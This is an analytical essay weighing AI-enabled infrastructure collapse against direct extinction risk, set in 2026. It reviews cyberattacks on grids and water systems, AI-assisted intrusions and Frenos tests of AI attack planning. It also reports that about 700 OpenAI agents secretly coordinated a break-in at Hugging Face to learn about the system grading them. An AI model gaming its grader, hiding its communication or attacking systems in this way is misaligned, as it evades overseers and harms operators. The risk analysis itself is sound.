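# AI and civilisational collapse: is crippled infrastructure a greater danger than direct extinction?

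## The claim, its versions and the terms it needs

Critical infrastructure means the systems that supply power, water, food, transport, communications, payments and health care. Computers run most of it, so artificial intelligence (AI) can damage it in two ways. People can use AI to hack those computers, or AI systems can hack them on their own. Operators who hand their work to AI can also lose the service when the AI fails. A separate worry is that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, could escape control and kill everyone.

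Both worries reached a mass audience in September 2026. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, he wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the post had over 110 million views. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described a different danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) with aims their makers never intended could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

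Some people hold that crippled infrastructure is the greater danger. The essay *ASI Is a Risk to Our Digital Way of Life, Not Human Survival* states this position in its title (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The title makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that AI could take away the systems on which daily life runs, and the second is that humanity would survive losing them.

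BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, gives a simple version of the positive half of the claim. Drinking water, food deliveries and the electricity in homes and hospitals all depend on systems that hackers have already damaged. The difficulty of the work keeps attackers from bringing these systems down every day. An intruder has to get in, learn how the physical machinery behaves and stay hidden, often for months or years. AI reduces both the expertise and the time required. In June 2026 Amodei made the related argument that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, one of his own company's models, showed that the most advanced models could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Neither argument extends to collapse. BlueDot describes lost lives and severe economic damage from a temporary loss of service, and much more would have to happen for a civilisation to end.

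The negative half rests mostly on doubts about how AI would kill everybody. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepted that AI already does harm and carries many real risks. But he had never seen anyone from the other camp give a sophisticated explanation of how a motive and superintelligence would together lead to human extinction. Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, wrote in Scientific American in 2025 that even after society had started to collapse, an AI would have to take further action to cause full extinction.

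These arguments against the prediction of extinction do not support the fear of collapse. A person can doubt that AI will kill everyone and doubt just as much that it will disable the world's power grids for half a year. Marcus's demand for a worked-out mechanism applies to both predictions.

The comparison is between two routes. On the infrastructure route, AI-driven disruption of critical infrastructure leads to mass death or collapse. On the direct route, an AI system, or people using one, kills all humans without collapse being the main cause. Some scenarios mix the two. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* includes a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure among the things a rogue AI might do. This scenario belongs to the infrastructure route if people die because food and water stop, but to the direct route if the attack only disorganises the defenders and a pathogen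 then kills people. If the cause of death is left open, the same scenario can be counted under both routes.

### Five outcomes

Everyday speech runs together outcomes that differ in who dies, what stops working and whether anyone can put it right.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Some critical systems fail for a time, and people restore them | The NotPetya malware halts the shipping company Maersk for a week |
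| Catastrophe | An event kills at least 10% of humanity, some 800 million people, within five years | Food supplies fail across several continents and a billion people starve |
| Civilisational collapse | Nearly all of the world's critical systems fail together for more than six months | Power, payments and telephones go down on every continent in spring and are still down in winter |
| Extinction | No living human remains | A pathogen reaches every population, remote islands included, and nobody survives it |
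| Permanent disempowerment | Humans survive but lose for good any real influence over the future | People live in comfort while AI systems run industry, armies and governments, and nobody can take that power back |

Disruption covers a very wide range of harm. BlueDot puts the damage from NotPetya at more than $10 billion. Amodei fears a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), which would cost many times as much. Both count as disruption if services come back. An outage that killed 50 million people would be one of the worst disasters in history but would still fall far short of a catastrophe by this measure.

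The 10% and six-month thresholds are conventions, and other writers set different ones or none. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set no numerical threshold for collapse. They ask assessors to name the functions lost, measure the loss and state what would count as restoring them. They also distinguish long collapses from irreversible ones, in which societies permanently lose the ability to recover. Societies might stay reduced for centuries without losing that ability.

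An existential catastrophe is any outcome that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its prospects. Extinction, permanent disempowerment and a collapse that the survivors can never undo all qualify. The outcomes in the table do not necessarily lead from one to the next. Disempowerment, for example, could happen without a disaster, through years of delegation to AI in a prosperous society. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and some might, because people live in many places and depend on the grid to very different degrees.

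### What "doom" leaves out

Much of the public argument reduces this table to one number, "p(doom)", a person's best guess at the probability that AI brings about doom. Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction by it, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. If someone gives extinction a 2% chance, irreversible collapse without extinction 3%, and permanent disempowerment without either of them 10%, their p(doom) could be 2%, 5% or 15%, depending on the definition. Two people with exactly these beliefs could therefore give different answers and think they disagree.

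The figures in circulation refer to different events and different dates. Within a few lines, Axios reported a probability of human extinction within the next decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and a probability from Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger's post, which Marcus reproduces, opens by agreeing with Coxon, but Coxon wrote about the end of this decade and Hubinger about the next ten years, to 2036.

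Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, was more careful. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment (the work of making an AI's aims match human ones). If that happens, he added, "most people could die". He made the claim conditional and wrote "most people" rather than everyone, so classing it as a prediction of extinction would misrepresent him.

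A p(doom) of 20% that includes collapse as well as extinction can't be meaningfully compared with the chance that AI brings down the world's infrastructure, because some of the same futures count towards both figures. The only remedy is to ask each speaker what outcome and period their estimate covers and whether it depends on any condition, and to set aside estimates that come without these details.

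Terms on the infrastructure side are also vague. For *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, Sabin (2026) asked security professionals about Amodei's warning. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify replied that it was more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. Dhamani thought a seizure of the whole internet nearly impossible because it runs across so many different networks. Rahul Madduluri of the firm Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could do many billions of dollars of damage today. The two answers are compatible because they concern different events, neither of which is a collapse.

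### Three versions of the claim

With the outcomes apart, "AI threatens civilisation more by crippling infrastructure" turns out to have at least three readings.

- **The likelihood version:** over the next decade, the infrastructure route is more likely than the direct route to run its course.
- **The death-toll version:** over the next decade, the infrastructure route carries more expected deaths, meaning the probability of each outcome times the number it would kill, added up.
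- **The long-term version:** the infrastructure route carries more of the risk of existential catastrophe, over the next decade and beyond it.

The likelihood version of the claim is meaningless unless it specifies how severe an infrastructure failure must be to count. If any blackout counts, the claim is trivially true, because blackouts happen every year and human extinction has never happened. It becomes a serious claim when the failure has to cause a catastrophe or a collapse.

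The claim can be true in one version and false in another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe by the infrastructure route is 3% over the decade and the chance of extinction by the direct route is 1%, in a world of 8 billion people. The likelihood version is then true, because the infrastructure catastrophe is three times as likely. If that catastrophe would kill 1 billion people, the death-toll version is false, because the expected toll is 30 million for the infrastructure route (3% of 1 billion) and 80 million for the direct route (1% of 8 billion). If it would kill 4 billion, the infrastructure route's expected toll is 120 million and the death-toll version is true. The long-term version could still be false. If only one in a hundred such catastrophes ended in extinction or some other permanent loss, the infrastructure route would add 0.03% of existential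 risk, compared with 1% from the direct route.

The long-term version can also hold where the death-toll version fails. Suppose a collapse kills 1 billion people, as in the earlier example, and survivors never rebuild in half of all cases. The infrastructure route then poses a 1.5% existential risk, compared with 1% for direct extinction, though its expected deaths remain far lower. The comparison in that case depends on whether people could recover from a collapse, which has little to do with computers.

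Direct extinction kills everyone by definition, so within one decade, a catastrophe by the infrastructure route can carry more expected deaths only if it is also more likely. A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would have to be more than ten times as likely as direct extinction. Evidence that the infrastructure route is somewhat likelier would therefore establish the likelihood version of the claim but not the others.

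Which version of the claim matters depends on a person's responsibilities and values. A grid operator or a minister with a ten-year budget has good reason to care about likelihood, because their successors will face the most likely disasters. Someone who counts every life equally, but only lives now at stake, will care about the death toll. People who give great weight to future generations focus on the long-term version, and some of them reject the others outright. A contributor to a study by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) objected that its questions about human resilience assumed humans would continue to exist, and argued that all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". A person who holds this view can accept that infrastructure failure is more likely and even deadlier in expectation, and still put extinction first. One weakness of the argument is that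 it treats resilience as separate from survival, when the ability to recover from a collapse itself protects against permanent loss.

Permanent disempowerment fits neither the infrastructure route nor the direct extinction route. A forecaster who expects AI systems to take power but leave people alive may think that AI poses a large existential risk and that very little of that risk comes from killing. That forecaster could accept the long-term version of the claim as a comparison with direct extinction but reject it as a statement about AI's existential risk as a whole.

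### From a first failure to an existential outcome

It is much easier to show that AI could switch off a city's power than to show that it could end civilisation, and a writer can move from the first claim to the second without anyone noticing. Sienicki and Sienicki guard against this by setting out the path as a chain: a hazardous process involving AI has real-world effects; the effects spread on a large scale; attempts to intervene fail; a civilisation-scale catastrophe follows; preservation and recovery fail; and the outcome becomes existential. They say that each step requires its own empirical or theoretical argument, and that evidence for one does not carry over to the next.

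The reason is that each link in the chain needs its own evidence, often from different experts, and even an excellent result at the first link is no evidence about the last. For an attack on a power company, tests can show that an AI model finds flaws in the company's software, but engineers who know the equipment would have to judge whether those flaws let anyone open a breaker. How far the blackout spreads depends on how the grid connects to its neighbours, and how long it lasts depends on crews and spare parts. Whether people then die in large numbers depends on food stocks, weather and what neighbouring regions can send. Historians, agronomists and population biologists would have to assess the last link, from mass death to permanent loss.

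The chain has six steps. If each had a 50% chance of happening once all the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all six would be one in 64. That figure is only an illustration, as Sienicki and Sienicki estimate no probabilities. A long chain also doesn't prove safety, because a single cause can raise several of the conditional probabilities together. For example, an attack that disables the telephone network both spreads the harm and hinders repair crews. Sienicki and Sienicki add that some steps may happen at the same time and others may be skipped.

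They also give the accounting behind the long-term version. Let C be a catastrophe reached by the infrastructure route, E an existential outcome of any kind involving AI, and Q the probability, once C has happened, that humanity still avoids every existential outcome. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The first term is the part of the risk that comes through infrastructure failure. The second covers direct extinction, and disempowerment without a prior infrastructure catastrophe. The equation follows from the rules of probability and doesn't explain causes, but it shows where people can disagree without noticing. Two people may agree on P(C), the chance that infrastructure fails catastrophically, yet differ a hundredfold on the resulting existential risk because one puts Q at 99.9% and the other at 90%.

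Q is also the hardest term to learn about. If a society has not recovered after 20 years, we know only that recovery takes more than 20 years. Anyone who calls the loss permanent has to explain what would stop the survivors' descendants from rebuilding.

### How infrastructures depend on one another

At the second link, harm spreads because critical systems depend on one another. Electric pumps push water through treatment plants and up to tall buildings. Refineries, many pipelines and the pumps at filling stations also run on electricity. Telephone masts have batteries that typically last for hours, and larger sites have diesel generators that can run for as long as they are refuelled. The food supply needs fuel for tractors and lorries, electricity for mills and cold stores, water for crops and processing, and communications for orders and payments.

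The power system also depends on the systems it supplies. Gas-fired power stations need gas delivered by pipeline, and many stations need cooling water. Engineers restarting a dead grid have to bring generators and customers back in step, so they need a communications network that still works. These loops make a long outage different in kind from a short one. A waterworks with a generator can supply a town until its fuel runs out. Then it needs a tanker, which needs a depot with working pumps, a driver with fuel to get to work and a dispatcher with a telephone. In an ordinary blackout, the power returns before any of this matters, or help comes from the next region, but in a global collapse that help would not come because the next region would have no power either.

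A cascading failure spreads because other parts of a system, or other systems, depend on the part that failed. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2010 network model by Buldyrev and colleagues in which two interdependent networks were more fragile together than either was alone. They caution that in real infrastructure, connection alone does not prove that a failure will spread. Spare capacity, independent operators and manual procedures can stop it, and only evidence about actual dependencies can show whether they would. Feedback can make a cascade worse, when a later breakdown aggravates an earlier one, or weaker, when a prompt repair damps the whole sequence. Coordination can also fail, so a country may still have its engineers, transformers and fuel but be unable to bring them to the same place.

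In a common-mode failure, many systems fail at once because they share a component, a supplier or an AI model, without one having to bring down another. Madduluri was describing this kind of failure when he told Sabin that a swarm could do damage all over the world by breaking into just a handful of companies whose software many others rely on. A common-mode failure can combine with a cascade, but simultaneous failures do not prove that a cascade occurred. Barriers between systems slow a cascade, while protecting against a common-mode failure requires systems to use different components, suppliers and models, so that one flaw does not affect them all. Backups need the same variety. If a hospital, a grid control room and a water company all run their emergency links through the same satellite operator, one fault disables all three links.

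## Establishing what attacks on infrastructure have done so far

Researchers can measure the harm that attacks on critical infrastructure have done by counting either intrusions (every network that hackers entered) or losses (how many people went without power, water or fuel, and for how long). Intrusions give earlier warning, because hackers can sit in a network for years before they damage anything. But the count also rises whenever defenders look harder, and an intrusion doesn't by itself cut off anyone's supply. Crippled infrastructure would endanger civilisation by depriving people of what they need to live, so losses are the better baseline, with intrusions counted separately.

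AI's part in an attack needs a standard of proof too. A strict standard requires recovered tools or logs, or a statement from investigators. A loose one requires only that AI would have made the attack easier and that hackers were using it at the time. The strict standard misses cases because hackers seldom leave a record of their chatbot sessions. But the loose one would include nearly every attack of 2026, so it couldn't show what AI has changed. The strict standard is therefore more useful, as long as a lack of proof isn't taken to mean that AI played no part.

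### The record before AI

Ukraine is still the clearest case of hackers cutting off electricity. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power at three regional electricity companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without it for one to six hours. A customer is a metered connection, often a whole household, so the number of people affected was larger. Engineers went to the substations and restored power by hand. A year later, a second attack, on a transmission substation near Kyiv, cut about a fifth of the city's supply for a little over an hour. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, names Russia as the attacker, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

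In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries roughly 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company itself then shut the pipeline as a precaution, although *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, an opinion column in the Washington Free Beacon, says the criminals stopped the fuel until they received their ransom. The company paid about $4.4 million within a day or so, but the pipeline stayed shut for more than five days. Motorists rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The loss came from the company's decision to shut down machinery that the hackers had not touched, which is one reason the number of hacked machines is a poor guide to harm.

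All three attacks happened before AI models could have helped with them. Each one hit targets in a single country, unlike the NotPetya and WannaCry malware, which spread around the world in 2017.

### American water systems in July 2026

In April, the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026), and three other US agencies warned that Iran-linked hackers had already caused some disruption at drinking-water and wastewater plants. A much larger wave of attacks in the last week of July targeted industrial controllers, the small computers (often programmable logic controllers, or PLCs) that run pumps, valves, breakers and other machinery.

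Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, was among the first places where the problem was noticed. An operator arrived on a Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump dead. The city asked residents to save water and drew on a local storage tank. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours, McLaughlin reported, and the town held its annual Pie Day a few days later. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a brief state of emergency. In Clayton County, outside Atlanta, a pumping station failed overnight and officials issued a short boil-water notice. New Jersey and Michigan also had outages.

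The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice of 30 July, gave the first official account of the attacks. Water companies in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Operators had lost the ability to monitor their equipment and, in some cases, to control it. The effects included flooding and loss of pressure, which endangers health because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. On the same day, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), reported boil-water notices and plants that had to be run by hand.

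The numbers grew over the following month. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that hackers disrupted controls in more than 30 communities in that state. CISA then counted more than 100 systems targeted nationally in July, with reports from at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). That count includes targeted systems whether or not they stopped working, and CISA added that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

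Accounts of the damage don't quite agree. Nikita Shah of CSIS, a Washington think tank, writes in *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* that manual overrides and backup water prevented severe effects such as flooding or contamination. But utilities had told the FBI about flooding. Because the FBI heard this first-hand, it is probably safer to assume that some minor flooding happened.

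The US government had not named a culprit by mid-August, though officials and security firms suspected Iran. McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no Iranian group had taken credit, but CSIS reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group with suspected links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. Shah also notes that Iranian groups exaggerate their attacks for effect, so the claim is weak evidence by itself. The group's defacement of controllers at a water plant in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023 is better evidence.

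Neither the FBI and EPA notice nor CISA's alert mentions AI. The hackers targeted devices that anyone could reach over the internet, many of which still had their default passwords.

### A British generator

The British case was much smaller than the headlines suggested. On 22 August the Telegraph reported that Iran-linked hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. SecurityWeek pointed out that later stories by the BBC, the Guardian and the Financial Times were based largely on the Telegraph's, so the four reports provide little more evidence than one. Government statements are a better check. According to Reuters' *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran-linked cyber attack reports*, ministers briefed the heads of energy companies and saw no threat to the wider electricity system. A government spokesperson confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive that an incident had affected "a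 small-scale energy generator".

Energy Minister Michael Shanks went further, calling the generator "tiny" and stating that "nobody lost power", according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). Another official, quoted in The Jerusalem Post from the Telegraph's story, said the site was far below the size at which operators must by law report cyber incidents to the government. The government has confirmed the incident but has not publicly blamed Iran, and a group calling itself APT Iran denied that the country was involved. Officials have not said what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached, and nobody has shown that the hackers used AI.

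This case also shows why counts of intrusions are a poor measure of disruption. In June the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number of attacks on the country's critical infrastructure at 200 in 12 months, three-quarters of them by hostile states. No household lost electricity in the one that made the front pages. Financial losses can be a poor measure too. An attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy $2.5 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but did not cut off anyone's power or water.

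### Where investigators have found AI

The best-documented use of AI against a utility took place in Mexico. The security firm Gambit recovered a large collection of an unknown intruder's working material, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, examined the part that concerned a water company. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The water company supplies roughly five million people in and around Monterrey, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). Claude helped the intruder look for a way from the company's office computers to its machinery.

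The intruder got into the Monterrey water company's office network in January but tried and failed to get into the network that controls the water, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers target Mexican water utility in AI-driven campaign*. The intruder used AI for much of the work, and the target was about 3,000 times as large as the one in Braham, where the attackers needed little skill to stop a pump. Yet the Monterrey company kept control of its pumps. In these two cases, how well the operator had protected its controllers mattered more than whether the attacker had AI.

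In July, suspected state-linked hackers ran a more automated campaign, using AI agents with publicly available tools. In four days the agents compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then moved on to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Paubox's *AI agents complete a four day intrusion* takes these figures from a report in The Register and says researchers described the operation as near-autonomous. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), from the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, adds that the attackers launched 12 waves with up to eight agents in each, and that a nuclear safety regulator was among the victims. The attackers took data and login details, but neither account describes a power cut. Because stolen logins can be used to get back in later, the breaches count as intrusions of a more serious kind.

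In August, the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that hackers were using AI-generated programs, disguised as ordinary monitoring software, against Siemens controllers in the United States. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies judged that the hackers were probably exploring these sites and building their abilities so they could cause disruption later. The agencies listed possible consequences, from damaged equipment to failures that spread between connected systems, but reported no outage.

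*NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) notes that the agencies did not name the hackers either. Brian Proctor, an industrial security specialist, told Greig that this activity was the first half of an attack and that the second half takes little effort once the first is done. Proctor's firm, Frenos, sells security testing to industrial operators and so benefits when they are alarmed, though the agencies interpret the hackers' intentions similarly. His claim leaves out the operators' response. Someone who can write to a controller may stop a pump, but how long the town goes without water depends on whether the crew can run the pump by hand.

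AI also seems to be increasing the number of attempted attacks. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, Bloomberg reported on 24 August that Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI could launch more than twice as many cyberattacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly used DeepSeek, a Chinese model that is less capable than some others but cheaper to run and less likely to refuse malicious requests. The figure counts attacks launched, so it isn't evidence that any service was lost.

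In all these cases people directed the AI. The main example of AI systems attacking on their own is the break-in in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety also reports that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had found a way to exchange messages during tests, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. They were looking for information about the system that graded them. No public service depended on what they attacked, but the case removes one possible doubt about the infrastructure route, which is whether a large group of agents would ever carry out a joint attack that nobody had ordered.

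### How AI gets the credit for default passwords

By late August, the water attacks, the British generator and the Siemens warning had become a single story. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) covered all three under a headline about AI "supercharging" hacks of everyday utilities, and linked the AI-generated program to a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. The Center for AI Safety put the same events under a heading about hackers using AI to scale up their attacks.

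The official documents don't support the connection. The AI-generated programs were for Siemens controllers, but the FBI had seen the July tampering only on controllers made by Rockwell. CBINEWS states that there is no evidence of AI in the water attacks, and Shah calls them unsophisticated. A link could still turn up. Greig notes that federal agencies had warned in July about Iran-linked hackers targeting several makes of controller, including Siemens. An expert at the security firm Nozomi Networks also told Sabin, with medium confidence, that one group was behind both the American and the British attacks. But even if one group did everything, it might have used AI for one job and a list of factory passwords for another.

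Sabin's article also quotes experts who think AI has reduced the time and expertise hackers need but has not changed how they break in. A reader who remembers only the headline may still blame AI for the attacks on a hundred American water systems. The damage from AI would then appear to have jumped in a single month, and any forecast based on that jump would be too high. A utility manager may also conclude that the plant needs protection from an advanced AI, when the most urgent job is to change the password and take the controller off the internet.

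The Center for AI Safety repeats a good argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that AI could make small utilities worth attacking in the future. American water supply is split among so many plants that attacking them one by one has taken a hacker more effort than the disruption was worth. If AI does most of the searching and breaking in, hackers can attack thousands of plants at once. The events of July make this more worrying because they showed how many plants can be attacked with hardly any skill, but they weren't an example of AI being used this way.

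### Tests of AI on industrial systems

Tests come closer to measuring what AI adds to such attacks. In the autumn of 2026, Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. It ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 called for a complete attack plan. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports how often the models succeeded.

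| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| The three best performers | Roughly 90% |
| Three models that Frenos placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Three models that Frenos ranked at the frontier did worse than an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so general ability is not a reliable guide to skill at this task. Frenos didn't name the models, which makes it hard for others to find out why. The open-weight figure of 36.2% probably deserves more attention than the 90%, because a company can monitor customers who use a model on its own servers and cut them off, but it can't do this with a copy on someone else's machine.

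These plans were never carried out on any machine. Frenos also supplied the information about the targets, which a real attacker would have to gather and might get wrong. But its researchers used a fairly simple set-up and think better tools would have raised the scores. I think the first two limits make the success rates too high and the third makes them too low, so the rates can't be turned into a probability that an attack would work.

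Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported in September that Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers that water utilities use. CBINEWS reported that University of Toronto researchers built a self-spreading program around an open-weight model from 2025, and that it found known weaknesses in a test version of a company network and moved from machine to machine without help. The test used an office network, the part of the Monterrey water company that was breached, and doesn't show that the program could have crossed into the machinery.

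### How many people lost service

| Attack | Who lost service | For how long | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | 1 to 6 hours | None |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Users of about a fifth of the city's supply | A little over an hour | None |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Drivers in the eastern US, number unknown | Pipeline shut for more than 5 days | None |
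| US water systems, July 2026 | Some residents in several states, total unknown | About 2 hours in Braham; some plants ran by hand for longer | Not shown |
| British generator, July 2026 | Nobody | Generator off for 4 days | Not shown |
| Monterrey water company, 2025–26 | No reported loss | – | Shown |
| Energy companies, July 2026 | No reported loss | – | Shown |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | No reported loss | – | Shown |

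Investigators have found that AI was used in three attacks on infrastructure, and no customer is known to have lost power or water in any of them. As far as anyone has shown, the attacks that did interrupt a service did not need AI, and the worst blackout they caused ended within six hours.

The biggest gap in the table is the American water total, because the agencies counted utilities and not people. If all 100 systems had been the size of Braham and had lost their supply for two hours, 170,000 people would have gone without water for that time. Some of the utilities were larger, and many of the 100 lost nothing, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The estimate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to matter for the comparison with extinction, where the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe kills some 800 million people.

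### Why small losses are weak evidence of safety

The losses from infrastructure attacks so far were small for particular reasons, and some of those reasons might not hold in a larger attack. This record therefore doesn't prove that such attacks will remain only a nuisance.

The harm an attack does depends partly on which system it hits. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that American water systems mostly aren't connected to one another, so a failure stays in its own community. Four in five are small, and together they supply only 7% of customers. Fewer than one in ten serve 10,000 people or more, but these supply 84%. In 2024 the EPA's inspector general examined 1,062 of the largest systems and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97, which served about 26.6 million people. Local electricity networks, by contrast, depend on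 a shared transmission system, and an attack on that could affect several states.

The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each plant also depended partly on whether the staff could switch to running it by hand, as they could in Braham. The disruption would have lasted longer at a plant that had let its experienced operators go, or in a town with no water in its tank.

The attackers' aims mattered as well. Shah argues that Iran disrupted the water to frighten Americans, and that disabling a pump in a small town does this nearly as well as cutting off a city's supply. Other hackers have reason to do no visible damage for now, so they won't appear in a tally of losses until they act. US officials have warned for years about one such group, the Chinese-linked Volt Typhoon, which has hidden inside American infrastructure and kept its access for use in a possible war over Taiwan.

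Lack of knowledge also held attackers back, and AI could make the most difference here. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told CBINEWS's sources that industrial systems owed much of their protection to how few specialists understood them. An AI agent can now supply that understanding to anyone who asks, so the most capable states may no longer be the only groups that could attempt something like the Ukrainian blackouts.

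Past attacks are still useful evidence. Russia had the skill, the access and, from 2022, the motive of an all-out war, but the blackouts that its hackers caused in 2015 and 2016 ended within hours because people could close breakers by hand. This is evidence against the view that a successful hack easily leads to a long blackout. It is much weaker evidence against the danger of an attack that destroys equipment, or one that hits so many places at once that there are not enough engineers to reach them all.

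## Estimating what a far larger attack would take

No recorded attack on infrastructure has come close to causing a catastrophe, so analysts have to estimate the danger without a precedent. They do this in two ways. Some assume that a huge attack succeeds and add up the cost, as insurers do to check whether they could pay the claims. Others start from a given amount of damage and work out what an attacker would need to cause it, who has those means, who would use them and what AI would change.

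An insurer's scenario can describe the harm in detail but not its likelihood, because the insurer assumes that the attack succeeds. Working backwards does help estimate likelihood, though it relies on many numbers that nobody has measured. It is still the better method for comparing two risks, with scenarios as a check on the size of the harm. The usual mistake at this step is to quote a scenario's cost as if it were an estimate of the risk.

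The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, published two studies in July 2026 that start from a far larger attack and estimate what it would take. One is about the American power grid and the other is about self-spreading malware, and they reach different conclusions about what holds attackers back.

### A week without power for 100 million people

In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that to cause $100 billion in losses, an attack would have to leave around 100 million people, nearly a third of the country, without power for roughly a week. Van der Merwe puts this at about 10,000 times the scale of any cyberattack on a grid so far.

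The comparison can be checked in person-days of outage, each being one person without power for one day. The imagined attack, which cuts off a hundred million people for seven days, causes 700 million person-days. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine cut off 225,000 customers for at most six hours, which is about 56,000 customer-days, or 140,000 person-days if each connection served 2.5 people. The imagined attack is therefore about 5,000 times as large if the Ukrainian figure counts people, and about 12,000 times as large if it counts connections.

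Van der Merwe considered two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage equipment that the grid can't do without, which would keep it out of service until someone replaced it. Or they could set off a cascading blackout without damaging equipment, but engineers would end it by reconnecting the system unless the attackers kept interfering for days while thousands of people tried to stop them. Van der Merwe found no single narrow technical obstacle, such as a program that almost nobody can write, to either approach. The main limit appears to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to combine very different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

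The best-known insurance scenario is similar in size. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge imagined hackers blacking out 15 US states and Washington, D.C. The attack leaves 93 million people without power, according to Insurance Journal. Fortune (2015) reports that the hackers take 50 of the region's almost 700 generators offline and that the blackout lasts about four days. The cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in a version where the hackers take twice as many generators offline.

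Lloyd's blackout amounts to about 370 million person-days, roughly half as many as in van der Merwe's GovAI study, yet it costs more than twice as much. Each person-day costs about $650 in the Lloyd's scenario and $140 in the GovAI study. Part of the gap probably comes from Lloyd's broad count of knock-on losses across the economy. At the Lloyd's rate, a blackout of the same area would reach $100 billion in less than two days. A "$100 billion grid attack" can therefore refer to very different blackouts, so it helps to compare attacks by people and time as well as by money.

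Lloyd's scenario also requires dozens of successful attacks, in line with van der Merwe's analysis. But it assumes those attacks succeed, so it is not evidence that anyone could carry them out. The scenario helps insurers prepare for the claims, which Insurance Journal puts at $21.4 billion to $71.1 billion.

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around that scenario. Attacks costing $10 billion look qualitatively easier and may be more useful warning thresholds for AI developers. If cost rises in proportion to person-days, a $10 billion attack would black out 10 million people for a week, which is still at least 500 times the Ukrainian record.

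### One flaw in millions of machines

A worm is malware that copies itself from computer to computer, so its makers don't have to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) examines worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data. The two most destructive recent examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, struck in 2017, within months of a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency.

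WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours. North Korea apparently released it to collect ransoms, but the payments came to only about $250,000. It stopped when a security researcher found and triggered a kill switch its makers had left in. NotPetya infected some 670,000 machines. Russia aimed it at Ukraine, but it also hit companies elsewhere, including some in Russia. Maersk nearly lost all its data, but a power cut in Ghana happened to have kept one vital backup computer offline.

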